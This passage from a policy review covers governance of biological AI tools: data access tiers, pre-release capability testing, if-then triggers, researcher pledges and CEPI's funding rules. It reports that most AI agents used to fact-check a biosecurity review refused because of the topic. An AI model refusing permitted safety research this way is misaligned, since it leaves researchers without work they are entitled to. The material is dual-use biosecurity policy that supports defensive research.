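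Privately held data complicates restrictions even within one country. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (National Academies, 2025) explains that American companies don't have to submit self-funded data to national repositories and are responsible for keeping it secure. A binding law could cover these companies, but regulators would first have to find out what data each one holds.

### The Belfer Center's recommendations and action in Congress

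The Belfer Center cites the BDL proposal in its August 2026 report and agrees that governments should act before researchers fully understand which data are dangerous. Its recommendations on data include the following:

- NIH should extend the tiered access it uses for human genetic data to more of the biological datasets used in AI training.
- Congress should require developers of frontier AI models to disclose which categories of biological data they train on.
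- A central federal office should set standards for biological datasets, including synthetic ones generated by AI, and manage access to them.
- Federal agencies should adopt common risk tiers and give accredited researchers a faster route to higher-risk data.
- The government should review foreign access to high-risk datasets and consider export controls on some training data.

This plan is broader than the BDL proposal, since it addresses foreign competition and fragmented databases as well as misuse. Including synthetic data closes a possible loophole, because companies increasingly train models on it. But the disclosure rule could miss many biological AI tools if "frontier" refers only to the largest general-purpose models. The Belfer Center also gives NIH a large role, while Bloomfield and colleagues want a neutral body in charge because they doubt that a research funder can be objective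 about the work it pays for.

Congress has begun to consider parts of this. In 2025, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, recommended a central office for biological data. That December, Pannu (2025) urged lawmakers in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* to pass a bill creating a "Web of Biological Data" with tiers of access. In June 2026, members of both chambers introduced legislation to designate biological data a strategic national resource. None of these measures adopts the five levels, and in August the Belfer Center still listed major sequence databases such as GenBank as mostly open.

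## What testing should come before release?

Risk ratings rely on judgment. In a pre-release evaluation, someone gives the model a task and measures how well it performs.

The main proposals broadly agree that developers should test first for the capabilities that could do the most damage, decide in advance which results would be worrying, and delay or restrict release if the model produces them. Turning this outline into a standard test for biological AI tools has proved much harder.

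### Which capabilities come first?

In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed that testing start with capabilities that could contribute to a human pandemic or a comparable disaster among animals or plants. They argued that testing for every conceivable misuse would be impossibly broad and hold back too much research.

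They also wanted tests to focus on what a model can do, such as predict how easily a virus will spread, rather than on its connection to particular pathogens. Lists of named pathogens make rules easy to follow, but a design tool could produce a hazard that isn't on any list. They adapted seven categories from US policy on dual-use laboratory research as a first set of capabilities to test for.

Someone still had to turn these broad categories into tasks with measurable results. Pannu and colleagues suggested that a bank of questions could test a language model and a computational task could test a biological AI tool. At the time, nobody had published an independent biosecurity assessment of a biological AI tool. Even among the 12 large AI developers that Pannu and colleagues reviewed in March 2024, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published which specific test results would trigger action. Anthropic,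 for example, would consult experts if its model raised non-experts' accuracy on weapons-related questions by more than 25% compared with using Google alone.

*Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025) shows that computing power is a poor guide to which models need testing. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required developers to report models trained mainly on biological data using more than 10²³ computing operations. AlphaFold3, which predicts the shapes of existing proteins, exceeded that threshold at 1.38 × 10²³. RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins, used only 2.14 × 10²⁰, less than 1/400 of the threshold, even though design may create more hazards than prediction.

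Smith and colleagues advised the British government in 2024 that evaluations were not yet a practical way to assess biological AI tools. They recommended that the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, regularly review the scientific literature and consult experts. This advice doesn't really conflict with the American proposal, because Pannu and colleagues were describing tests that had yet to be invented, while Smith and colleagues were recommending what a government could do immediately. CLTR and RAND later carried out a review of this kind for the Global Risk Index.

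According to Teran, NTI's working group on evaluations met in October 2024 and called for standardized tests, especially third-party tests that organizations could share. NTI did not add its group on comparable test results until summer 2026, which suggests that this work has moved slowly.

### What the US guidance covers

The most detailed guidance on testing comes from the US government, but it is meant for a different kind of model than biodesign tools. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is the second draft of voluntary guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

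The draft recommends testing a model during training, after training, and again when it becomes part of a larger system. Developers can begin with quick automated tests and move on to slower, more precise ones if the first results are worrying or unclear. They should try to get the best performance they can out of the model, including by fine-tuning it, since an attacker could do the same. They should also judge the added risk against what people can do with existing tools.

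If the safeguards don't reduce the risk enough, the developer should consider changing or delaying the release. The draft also suggests a margin of safety, because people keep finding new ways to use a model after it comes out. The margin should be larger when the possible harm is more severe or the estimate less certain.

These guidelines apply to general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters, which excludes most biological AI tools. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) had asked NIST to cover biological models explicitly and consider giving them their own section. The second draft added an appendix on chemical and biological misuse, but its evaluation advice covers models that assist people in a laboratory. According to the appendix, specialized models such as protein design tools typically need "other measurement approaches." Their developers can still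 use the reasoning in the guidelines.

### Building a test

The reasoning can be adapted to a biological AI tool in four steps:

1. **Choose a stand-in task.** A direct test of whether a tool could help make something dangerous might itself produce something dangerous. Testers instead choose a safe task that requires a similar ability.
2. **Measure a baseline.** Testers give the same task to the best tools that people can already get.
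3. **Set a threshold.** The team decides what result would be worrying before it sees how the new model performs. A team that is eager to publish could easily explain away a bad result afterward.
4. **Write down the decision.** The team states in advance what it will do if the model reaches the threshold.

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a university team has built a model that redesigns proteins. The team wants to know how well the model can make many changes to a protein while keeping it functional, an ability with many medical uses and some worrying ones. For the stand-in task, it chooses a harmless fluorescent protein, because a laboratory can easily see whether a redesigned version still glows.

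The best free tool proposes 200 versions, and 30 of them glow, a success rate of 15%. The team sets its threshold at twice that rate, or 30%, and subtracts five percentage points as a safety margin. If any result is 25% or higher, the team will withhold that form of release and ask biosecurity experts to design a more specific test. It then tests the new model twice, as built and after fine-tuning on public data.

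| Tool (invented results) | Versions that glow, out of 200 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best free tool | 30 | 15% |
| New model as built | 40 | 20% |
| New model after fine-tuning | 68 | 34% |

The two results for the new model lead to different decisions. The team can open an API that doesn't allow fine-tuning, because its users would have the version that scored 20%. The team holds back the weights, because anyone who downloaded them could fine-tune the model and reach 34%. If the team had tested the model only as built, it would have released the weights too.

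The team should still be careful about the 20% result. With only 200 versions tested, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be slightly above 25%. Testing 800 versions would halve the margin but take four times as much laboratory work.

A cheaper first step would be to compare the model's predictions with published measurements of fluorescent proteins. If the model did no better than the free tool, the team might not need the laboratory. But the published measurements could be in the model's training data, and the model might then score well by memorizing them. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft advises developers to avoid overlap between test and training data and to measure how much there is.

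Low scores on an easy stand-in task are fairly reassuring, because a model that fails at a simple task will probably fail at a harder one. High scores are more difficult to interpret, because skill with one glowing protein may not carry over to anything dangerous. The team therefore follows a high score with a more specific test rather than a permanent ban on release.

If developers compare each new tool with the best one already available, small improvements could add up to a large one without any tool crossing its threshold. They could avoid this by using the tools available on a fixed date as the baseline.

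### Obstacles to a common standard

Rivera expects general test sets to be difficult to develop because biodesign tools have such different inputs and outputs. A test with glowing proteins, for example, would be useless for a model that simulates how a disease spreads. It may be more realistic to standardize the procedure and write separate tasks for each category of tool, perhaps beginning with the eight categories in the Global Risk Index.

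The scores that developers already publish are also a poor substitute for a safety test. A common one measures how closely a model's ranking of protein variants matches their ranking in laboratory experiments. Rivera considers such scores valuable but hard to translate into risk. He wants tests more like the "uplift" studies used for language models, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model. For a biodesign tool, such a study could show how much the tool helps non-experts.

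*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), a review of the field, is mostly about how far benchmark results are from an estimate of real-world risk. Tests can overstate or understate that risk. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that an inexpensive test may suggest a danger that a more realistic test fails to confirm, while a narrow test can miss a capability.

Tests also become outdated. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the biology tasks used to test frontier models are no longer informative, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risk. A standard test for biological AI tools would probably need regular replacement too, so a single grant to develop one would not be enough.

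The most informative tests can also create hazardous information. A precise result, like the names of tools rated Red, could point an attacker to a tool, and the test itself might generate harmful designs. Some companies keep their tests secret for this reason, which prevents others from checking or reusing them. Pannu and colleagues suggested a secure system for developers to share tests with one another and with governments. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft suggests publishing general methods but considering a smaller audience for detailed scenarios and information about specific pathogens.

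Caution about biological information can also hinder people who study safety. Turner tried to use AI agents to fact-check his review, but nearly every model he used refused at some point because of the subject, and he eventually checked it himself.

Making and testing hundreds of proteins could cost a small academic laboratory more than training the model did, and few laboratories have biosecurity expertise. Rivera argues that researchers will need dedicated funding to develop evaluations.

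The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that organizations with limited resources use simple tests to compare a new model with a widely used one whose risks are better understood. If the new model is clearly weaker, it probably adds little risk. This makes sense for chatbots, but few biological AI tools have been tested thoroughly enough to be useful for comparison.

More money and attention would not guarantee a standard. Frontier AI developers are far richer than developers of biodesign tools, but they also have no agreed way to judge whether their safeguards work or to compare safeguards between models, according to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*.

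Testing one tool at a time also misses what several could do together. The Frontier Model Forum expects AI agents to increasingly coordinate multiple biological tools across a whole project, from planning experiments to improving designs. A tool that seems harmless alone might pose more risk when an agent can pass its output to another tool. A university laboratory can't test every combination, so it would make more sense for the companies that build the agents to test them with the most capable biological tools.

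### Testing every model or waiting for a trigger

Most biological AI tools probably don't need a biosecurity test. In 2025, the National Academies proposed a more selective "if-then" strategy, in which the US Department of Defense and the AI Safety Institute would watch for specific developments and respond when they occurred. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) reproduces and defends this proposal.

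Some triggers are new data. For example, if researchers found clear links between viruses' genetic sequences and the severity of the diseases they cause, the government would evaluate whether AI models could predict or design that property. Other triggers are new capabilities. If someone built a model that could predictably generate a new virus able to reproduce, the government would assess the risk of weapons development. Testers could evaluate models in a sandbox, a controlled environment separate from ordinary use.

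*The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* recommends if-then triggers for testing over broad restrictions because they respond to observable developments instead of speculation. Testing only when a trigger is met would also be much cheaper than testing every model. Triggers based on data might also give officials some warning before a model appeared.

The main weakness is timing, since a government that starts its assessment after a model is built may be too late if the developer has already released the weights. Several of the proposed responses call only for monitoring or assessment and don't settle whether to delay a release. People could also disagree about when triggers such as "clear associations" in the data have occurred.

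Triggers also cannot fully replace tests, because somebody usually has to test a model to find out whether it has the capability that is supposed to trigger a response. The thresholds that Pannu and colleagues proposed are if-then rules too, in which a measured result leads to an action chosen in advance. In practice, the two approaches differ in how many models need testing.

Giving the triggers to developers would solve part of the timing problem. For example, a team that planned to train on new pathogen measurements would have to test the model before release, while a team working on industrial enzymes could skip the test. The triggers would spare most developers from testing, but they could miss a general model with an unexpected ability. Testing a few of the most capable general models each year, even if they met no trigger, would help catch such abilities.

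### Do governments test biological AI tools?

In August 2026, the Belfer Center recommended that the US government require developers of high-risk AI systems to complete biosecurity evaluations before deployment, monitor for misuse afterward, and report incidents. A federal body such as CAISI would set the testing standards. Organizations that arranged independent audits and rigorous testing could receive tax credits, some protection from liability, or preference in government purchasing.

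The requirements would apply to advanced models and automated laboratories that, alone or in combination, exceed "defined compute and biological capability thresholds." Including combinations makes sense because agents use tools. But if a model had to exceed both thresholds, the rules might not cover small but capable biodesign tools like RFdiffusion. A capability threshold alone would suit these tools better, although regulators would need a reliable test of capability before they could enforce it.

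Other proposals give CAISI a large role. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that Congress fund CAISI's biosecurity work. BABL AI's *AI Report Warns Falling Barriers Could Put Bioterrorism Within Reach* describes a recommendation that CAISI lead evaluations of the most advanced biological AI tools, with help from other US agencies and foreign AI institutes.

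CAISI already tests AI models for dual-use biological capabilities, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). In May 2026, leading American AI companies agreed to submit models for government testing before release, as *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reported. The tests cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical weapons, but the government did not disclose what restrictions might follow a bad result.

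This work appears to concentrate on general-purpose models. In April 2026, for example, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a language model from China. There is no public sign that CAISI routinely tests protein design tools or genome models before release. Even for frontier models, testing was falling behind new capabilities, according to participants in discussions reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026).

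Britain's AI Security Institute experimented on biological models for its study of data filtering as a safeguard, but developers don't have to submit new tools to the institute for a similar check. Britain, like the United States, has no publicly known program for routinely testing biological AI tools.

Independent organizations could do some of this testing. But SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that companies developing frontier models often decide what outside testers may examine, and nothing requires them to act on the results. Outside testers can examine an open biological AI tool without permission, but usually only after its release. Keeping a model private makes it harder to misuse, but NTI warns that limited access can make its capabilities harder for outsiders to see. Developers could address both problems by giving a few trusted testers access before deciding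 how to release a model.

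## How does outside guidance differ from pledges written by researchers?

Most of the advice on safeguards, ratings, access and testing comes from people who don't build biological AI tools. In 2024, protein designers wrote their own pledge, the community commitments. The two groups differ most in how they would decide whether to release a tool. The protein designers would release tools openly by default, with exceptions for those that pose serious, unresolved risks, whereas NTI would first rate each tool's risk and give everyone access only to those rated lowest-risk.

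### What the protein designers promised

The pledge grew out of an October 2023 summit at the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design, whose director, David Baker, leads the group that developed RFdiffusion. Ethicists, science publishers and White House science staff attended along with computational biologists, according to the institute's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*. Ian Haydon, the institute's head of communications, was on the panel that prepared the text. He told GeekWire (2024) that the organizers modeled the summit on the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists drew up guidelines for genetic engineering.

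The organizers released the text, *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024), that March. More than 100 senior scientists from more than 20 countries supported it, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* (2024). It had 175 signatories by November and 186 by April 2025. Active developers and research group leaders can sign, and anyone else can join a separate list of supporters. The signatories include Baker and Frances Arnold, both Nobel laureates in chemistry, and researchers from the Arc Institute, EvolutionaryScale and Google DeepMind. They signed as individuals, so the pledge does not commit their employers.

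The signatories make ten promises. They will buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders, and they will help improve the screening. They will evaluate their software for risks, support better ways of evaluating it, and review the field's capabilities and risks at regular, secure meetings. They also promise to avoid research likely to cause overall harm, help respond to outbreaks, report concerning practices, communicate the benefits and risks of their work, and revise the text as needed and share it with newcomers.

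*Over 150 scientists commit to ensure AI safety in synthetic biology research*, a commentary on the launch, called the commitments "long on general principles and relatively short on concrete actions." That is fair to most of them, but the promise about buying DNA is concrete enough to check against a laboratory's purchase records. However, it covers only the signatory's own laboratory, so someone who downloads the signatory's tool can still buy DNA elsewhere.

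Other statements written by researchers focus less on biosecurity. AIBIO-UK (2025), a British research network, published a statement on AI across all of biology, with principles on human rights, biodiversity and fairness.

### The two texts side by side

NTI's access framework is the best outside text for comparison because it covers how widely to share a tool, the decision the protein designers are vaguest about.

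| | Community commitments, 2024 | NTI's access framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | A panel convened by protein designers | A policy consultant and an NTI program officer, with input from more than 30 experts |
| Whom it addresses | Individual scientists who develop AI for protein design | Developers of any biological AI tool, their funders, and platforms that host tools |
| How specific it is | Ten promises, with optional ways to carry them out | Access rules and suggested user checks for each risk level |
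| Open release | The starting point, with exceptions for meaningful, unresolved risks | For Level 1 tools only |
| Ranking of tools by risk | None | Four levels |
| Testing | Continuous evaluation, with no specified test | A risk rating during development, with no required test |
| Penalty for ignoring it | None | None |

The researchers' pledge and the outside guidance differ on open release. Signatories agree that release decisions "should start with the guiding principle of scientific openness," whereas Carter and Butchello write that only Level 1 tools "should be fully and openly released to all users."

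Carter and Butchello's example of a Level 2 tool is a general model trained on many kinds of protein sequences but not validated in a laboratory. A team that had signed the pledge could post such a model's weights for anyone to download if its evaluation found nothing serious. Under NTI's framework, people would have to identify themselves before downloading them.

The pledge is less clear about what it requires for a riskier tool. Signatories agree to limit access to systems with "identified meaningful and unresolved risks," but they don't define "meaningful." They would also judge a release "in the context of existing risks and risk mitigation strategies." This makes sense because releasing a tool adds little risk if people can already do the same things without it. But it also allows a team to count DNA screening as protection and decide that a powerful tool is safe to share. A team using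 NTI's scale couldn't lower a rating that way, because the levels depend on what the tool can do.

The protein designers commit to more testing than NTI asks for. They promise to "continuously evaluate the capabilities of our protein design software," and they suggest doing so before release. Carter and Butchello tell developers to "use a tiered risk framework to consider biosecurity risks during development," which a team could do without running any tests. However, the protein designers don't name a test or say what result would be worrying, so a few quick checks might satisfy their promise. Pannu and colleagues' 2024 testing proposal went further than either text by tying particular results to particular actions.

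The protein designers deliberately limited their pledge to their own field. Haydon told GeekWire that rules suited to language models or to AI trained on hospital data wouldn't necessarily work in molecular biology. Carter and Butchello's guidance for NTI covers every kind of biological AI tool. Neither text is strict about details. Signatories may carry out the commitments "in ways that are appropriate for them," and NTI's suggested checks on users are optional.

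The organizers of the pledge told GeekWire that they did not intend to enforce it. Even so, signatories have made a public promise, and colleagues can ask whether they kept it. Nobody has signed NTI's framework, so a developer who ignores it hasn't broken a promise. A funder can require its grantees to follow either text, as CEPI has done with the community commitments.

### How separate are the two groups?

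Biosecurity specialists and tool developers have taken part in each other's efforts. Participants in NTI's 2024 project on safeguards included a co-founder of the protein design company Cradle, two Google DeepMind employees and the executive director of the Institute for Protein Design. Anthony Gitter, a tool developer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, gave feedback on the 2026 framework and spoke at NTI's *AIxBio* event about it. Biosecurity specialists who signed the pledge as supporters include Anita Cicero and Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Piers Millett of IBBIS and Daniel Gerstein of RAND.

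NTI also treats the pledge as something to build on. In 2024, Carter and colleagues cited it as an example of how a community can raise awareness and establish norms, but noted that its "implementation details still need to be developed." Haydon had already called implementation "the next and most important step" when the pledge came out. The 2026 framework provides some of the missing detail. Carter and Butchello observe that many developers have committed to addressing risks but have had little help deciding which tools are risky or what to do about them.

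NTI's consultation may still have missed the strongest supporters of open release. Carter and Butchello name 30 participants in the 2026 project, none of whom is among the 186 signatories listed in April 2025. The project also began with interviews of people who had restricted access or considered doing so, and other developers might have objected more strongly to restrictions.

In the 2024 interviews, academic protein designers disagreed about restricting tools. Carter and colleagues report that parts of the field are suspicious of any restriction. Other interviewees saw advantages in keeping a tool closed, such as protecting a future patent or giving biologists time to finish their experiments before competitors could use the model. Companies often keep their tools private for commercial reasons. A pledge that treats openness as the default therefore doesn't represent everyone who designs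 proteins.

Both groups support DNA synthesis screening, but they differ on how much it can do alone. The signatories call DNA manufacturing "a key biosecurity checkpoint," and some supporters of the pledge would concentrate regulation there. DailyAI quoted one of them, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, as wanting controls on protein synthesis machines, "not the AI research itself." NTI wants screening to be one layer of protection, along with safeguards on the tools.

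### The Responsible Biodesign Workshop

In January 2025, members of both groups met in Washington to work out how to put the community commitments into practice. About 40 people attended in person. One of the hosts was Samuel Curtis, a policy researcher and the first biosecurity fellow at Rosetta Commons. Rosetta Commons is a consortium of more than 100 university and company laboratories that has produced many of the field's best-known tools, including RFdiffusion (Rosetta Commons, 2025). Sentinel Bio, which also funds NTI's work, helped pay for the fellowship, according to Curtis's account for Rosetta Commons (2025).

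The evening before the workshop, scientists gave talks to help policy specialists understand protein design. Rosetta Commons' *Biodesign in Focus* (2025) lists the workshop's four sessions: biosecurity risks, the use of design tools in pandemic preparedness, regulation at the point where digital designs become physical, and ways to carry out the commitments.

According to Rivera, several protein designers argued at the workshop that a design is not a hazard until someone makes it. They added that users must still test many designs in a laboratory to find one that works. Rivera accepts this for current tools but expects better ones to require less testing. He also thinks catching a threat at the design stage is more effective than waiting until someone has built it.

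The workshop led to a set of Recommended Actions for scientists, policy specialists and funders, which Rivera, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, published that June. The twelve authors included three signatories of the pledge as well as staff from CEPI and Sentinel Bio. Their recommendations cover three areas:

- making DNA screening better able to catch sequences designed with AI
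- assessing the benefits and risks of what design tools can do
- creating forums where scientists and policy specialists can keep working together

The three areas don't include managed access. The joint recommendations focus on work both groups already supported, so they don't show whether the groups could agree on when to withhold a tool.

Screening has since gained the broadest support. In 2026, AI company leaders, AI skeptics and life scientists backed an open letter asking US lawmakers to require it. The introduction to GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* calls screening "a rare point of consensus." The letter shows that the workshop participants chose a goal many other people shared, though the workshop itself probably did little to build such a wide coalition.

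Assessing the risks has been slower. In September 2025, Rivera found "little shared understanding of potential threat models," or descriptions of who might misuse a tool and how. He recommended that federal agencies develop these models with outside experts. CLTR and RAND published the Global Risk Index that month, but Carter and Butchello wrote in January 2026 that the field still had no established best practices for rating tools.

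The collaboration continued, and seven of the twelve people who wrote the Recommended Actions took part in NTI's project on managed access. Rivera was one of them, but he concluded in a September 2025 paper that managed access is "not the most appropriate control" for current tools. He thinks more capable tools may justify it soon, and he wants public computing facilities to be ready to host them.

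### Who should write the rules?

Members of Rosetta Commons presented the researchers' position in a comment to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, based on two discussions with scientists and a survey. They argued that there is little empirical evidence about the risks of purely computational research, and that governments should strengthen DNA screening first. They also wanted scientists closely involved in writing policy. Rosetta Commons (2025) warned that even non-binding government guidance "can have far-reaching effects on research through the incentives ..."

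The 2023 US executive order on AI set a computing threshold that missed RFdiffusion, an example of how rules can fail when they don't fit the tools. Curtis says the threshold made him wonder whether computing power indicated risk at all, and he explored the question with scientists during his fellowship. People who build the tools could have pointed out the problem early.

Researchers also bear most of the burden. An academic group that puts a tool behind an API has to pay for servers, maintain the software and decide which applicants to trust, usually with no extra money or staff. Other scientists lose the chance to modify the model freely. The people who write outside guidance don't bear these burdens, so they can easily underestimate them.

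The lack of evidence about risks is a weaker argument for leaving the rules to researchers, because it also gives reason to doubt the pledge. The signatories state that the benefits of current protein design technologies "far outweigh the potential for harm," even though the pledge commits them to evaluations that could test this. Without good evidence about the risks, it is too early to be confident that they are small.

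Biosecurity specialists argue that developers don't know enough about threats to judge their own tools. Carter and colleagues found that many developers and users were unaware of potential biosecurity risks and had few opportunities to help reduce them. Rivera, who is much more sympathetic to developers' objections, agrees that they need security experts to explain which threats matter. Some developers welcome such direction. One US national laboratory group built a detailed model of how epidemics would spread through the American population, and the group's government sponsor told it to restrict access to the model. The group told Carter and Butchello that the decision would have been much harder without this instruction.

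Developers also have an interest in whether a risk is judged "meaningful," since an openly released tool can attract users and recognition. Under the pledge, the people who make that judgment may be the ones who would lose most by finding such a risk. The signatories warn against exaggerating risks or using them as "an unjustified excuse to limit open science," but not against playing risks down. Biosecurity organizations have the opposite incentive, because their purpose is to reduce biological risks and they lose little if a harmless tool reaches fewer people.

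Some specialists who support the pledge consider any voluntary approach inadequate. *AI and biosecurity* (2024), in which Cicero and her colleagues called for national rules, describes the pledge as a "crucial first step." Cicero told TIME that such commitments were important but couldn't protect against the risks by themselves. She and her co-authors point out that society doesn't rely on voluntary promises alone for laboratories that handle live Ebola virus. They want governments to work with experts on tests that biological models must undergo before release. Their objection also applies to NTI's framework, which developers are free to ignore.

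Security specialists are better placed to describe the threats, while developers know what their models can do and which restrictions would ruin them for ordinary research. Signatories could already combine the pledge with NTI's guidance by treating a Level 3 or 4 rating on NTI's scale as a "meaningful" risk. Level 2 would be harder, because NTI wants users to identify themselves, while the pledge would usually favor releasing the model to everyone.

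## What do research funders require?

Developers face no penalty for ignoring the community commitments or NTI's framework, but a funder can impose one by writing the same advice into a grant agreement. The vaccine funder CEPI, the British charity Wellcome and Britain's public research funder UKRI all have misuse rules that cover AI work they pay for. CEPI asks the most of tool developers. US federal agencies have the harshest penalties but ask very little of purely computational work.

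### How advice becomes a condition

A funder has the most influence before it pays. It can ask how someone might misuse a tool, withhold the award until it gets a satisfactory answer, and write the promised safeguards into the contract. If the researcher then drops those safeguards, the funder can stop payment for breach of contract. NTI advises funders to include compliance requirements in funding agreements and take reasonable steps to see that researchers follow them. To save staff time, it suggests a rapid screen that clears low-risk proposals so that reviewers can concentrate on the others.

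Guidance for funders is less developed for AI than for laboratory work. In January, NTI (2026) issued guidance for the Bio Funders Compact, in which funders pledge to review the research they pay for, but NTI was still working on advice for projects done entirely on computers. A funder that has signed the compact therefore has to decide for itself what to ask the developer of a protein model.

### CEPI's nine requirements

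CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, approved its first Biosecurity Policy in December 2025. A self-assessment form from CEPI (2026) lists the policy's nine requirements. Awardees must:

1. follow the biosafety and biosecurity laws that apply to them
2. assess risks across the whole project
3. manage and oversee the project effectively
4. collect, manage and store samples properly
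5. prepare emergency response plans
6. protect data and information
7. assess whether the work could generate viruses with enhanced epidemic or pandemic potential
8. buy synthetic DNA and RNA responsibly
9. develop and apply emerging technologies responsibly

For each requirement, the awardee provides evidence and states whether its compliance is full, partial or not applicable. A biosecurity manager signs the form and promises to report changes that affect the safety measures. Awardees can also use the form to ask for money to fix a weakness. CEPI describes its approach as practical, flexible and partnership-oriented in its announcement of the policy, *Strengthening biosecurity and biosafety oversight*.

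The policy also expects awardees who use AI for biodesign to comply with the community commitments. The organizers of the commitments never meant to enforce them, but the policy makes them a term of the grant and allows CEPI to end funding for violations. An awardee who breaks the commitment to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders could lose funding.

Some of the commitments are too vague to work well as contract terms. CEPI would struggle to prove that an awardee had failed to limit access to a system with "meaningful" risks, since the pledge doesn't define the word. The policy partly solves this by letting CEPI require managed access, but CEPI still has to know which tools need it.

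### The AI risk form

CEPI gets that information from a form called *AI tool risk identification*, which it updated in February 2026. The form covers language models, biological AI tools, software that connects the two, and AI agents that use any of them. CEPI asks applicants to score four things:

| What the applicant judges | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an expert could use the tool to cause harm more efficiently or easily than with existing tools or techniques | 1, no change | 4, significant increase |
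| Whether a non-expert could use it to cause harm, deliberately or by accident | 1, neutral effect on barriers | 4, greatly lowers barriers |
| How far it operates without human guidance | 1, not autonomous | 4, highly autonomous |
| How its benefits compare with its risks | 1, benefits greatly outweigh risks | 5, risks greatly outweigh benefits |

Applicants explain each score and describe safeguards. The comparison with existing tools improves on NTI's four levels, which don't require one. The autonomy score also adds information that a rating of the underlying biological model would leave out.

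CEPI then asks whether the tool will be fully open source, and anyone who answers yes must justify that choice. Under the community commitments, by contrast, openness is the default.

Applicants also answer questions about safety measures. They state whether people will get the code or only an interface, and whether that interface will be open or restricted. They state whether they filtered the training data, what safeguards the interface has, and whether their own staff or outsiders will try to break those safeguards. They also state whether the proposal includes a budget for safety testing. Applicants can still request that money at this stage, and CEPI says it may pay for measures needed to reduce risk.

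CEPI does not require any of these measures for every project. An applicant could report that it neither filtered its data nor arranged outside testing and still get the grant if CEPI considered the tool harmless.

Finally, applicants score the risk that remains after safeguards, from 1 to 5. They rescore the same four items and add a fifth for laboratory work, scored 1 if there is none and 5 if there is any. The form requires an overall rating but has no formula for deriving it from the five scores, so two applicants with identical answers could report different ratings if one averaged the scores and the other took the highest.

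CEPI's biosecurity and technical staff review the answers. They can reach five outcomes:

- They need more information.
- They reject the tool, the activity or the proposed safeguards.
- They send the project for further review within CEPI because of its level of risk.
- They agree in principle, but require extra oversight and tracking of the risks before funding starts.
- They accept the project as described.

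CEPI refers applicants to the Global Risk Index for types of tools and their capabilities that could be misused, and to NTI's 2024 paper for examples of safeguards. It also refers them to the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines, which are less useful here because they address large general-purpose models. These documents give a small laboratory misuse scenarios that it would have had trouble writing itself. But CEPI doesn't attach consequences to the ratings in them. A team that concluded its tool resembled those rated Red in the Index would have to explain the risk, but the form wouldn't automatically require it to restrict access.

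The AI template may still change. In April 2026, CEPI listed it on its forms page as in development, but was already instructing awardees in the self-assessment form to complete the template.

### Does CEPI cover purely computational projects?

CEPI's policy and its FAQ describe the scope differently, which leaves some doubt about whether it includes projects with no laboratory work. The forms remove most of that doubt, because applicants can answer "no" when asked whether their project has a laboratory component. A project without one can therefore still need the AI form.

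CEPI's self-assessment and its AI form differ on which projects should complete the AI form. In the self-assessment, CEPI asks for the form from anyone "using or developing AI tools to predict or modify viral sequences." The AI form's instructions refer to projects that develop AI tools for any purpose. The self-assessment's wording clearly covers a team that uses someone else's model to redesign a viral protein, while only the AI form's wording covers a team that builds an AI tool to improve vaccine manufacturing. Either team would be sensible to fill in the form, since it is short and CEPI can quickly approve a harmless project.

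The scoring works less well for computational work. A project with no laboratory work automatically gets the lowest score on that item, even if it plans to publish a model that thousands of laboratories could use. The score is a reasonable measure of what might go wrong during the project, but CEPI can learn little from it about what other people could do with the tool afterward.

### Managed access to the Pandemic Preparedness Engine

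CEPI also has to apply safeguards to its own planned AI platform, the Pandemic Preparedness Engine. Agents on the platform would coordinate vaccine development, from data on circulating pathogens to regulatory submissions. The platform is meant to support the 100 Days Mission, the goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. Technical development has just begun, so the safeguards are planned but not yet in place.

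Users would face stricter checks for access to datasets and tools with higher dual-use risk. The plan resembles NTI's framework because Sarah Carter, a biosecurity consultant at CEPI, co-wrote both that framework and CEPI's account of the plan, *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine*.

CEPI can add biosecurity controls more easily than a university laboratory that hosts a single protein model, because its platform will already need access controls for clinical records, human genomes, licensed data and companies' private designs. People who need the full range of data and tools will sign legal agreements with CEPI and its partners, and these agreements can include biosecurity terms. The laboratory would have to create such agreements for biosecurity alone.

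Besides managed access, CEPI plans cybersecurity measures, a federated system in which data can stay with the organizations that hold them, and safeguards on individual models. An autonomous biosecurity agent might also monitor the whole system and flag possible misuse. Misuse would be difficult to detect because work on dangerous viruses would be normal on a vaccine platform. The agent would need information about what each user was supposed to be doing, much as the reviewers in *Know Your Scientist* would. RAND is helping CEPI identify ways someone could misuse the platform and decide which safeguards to build first.

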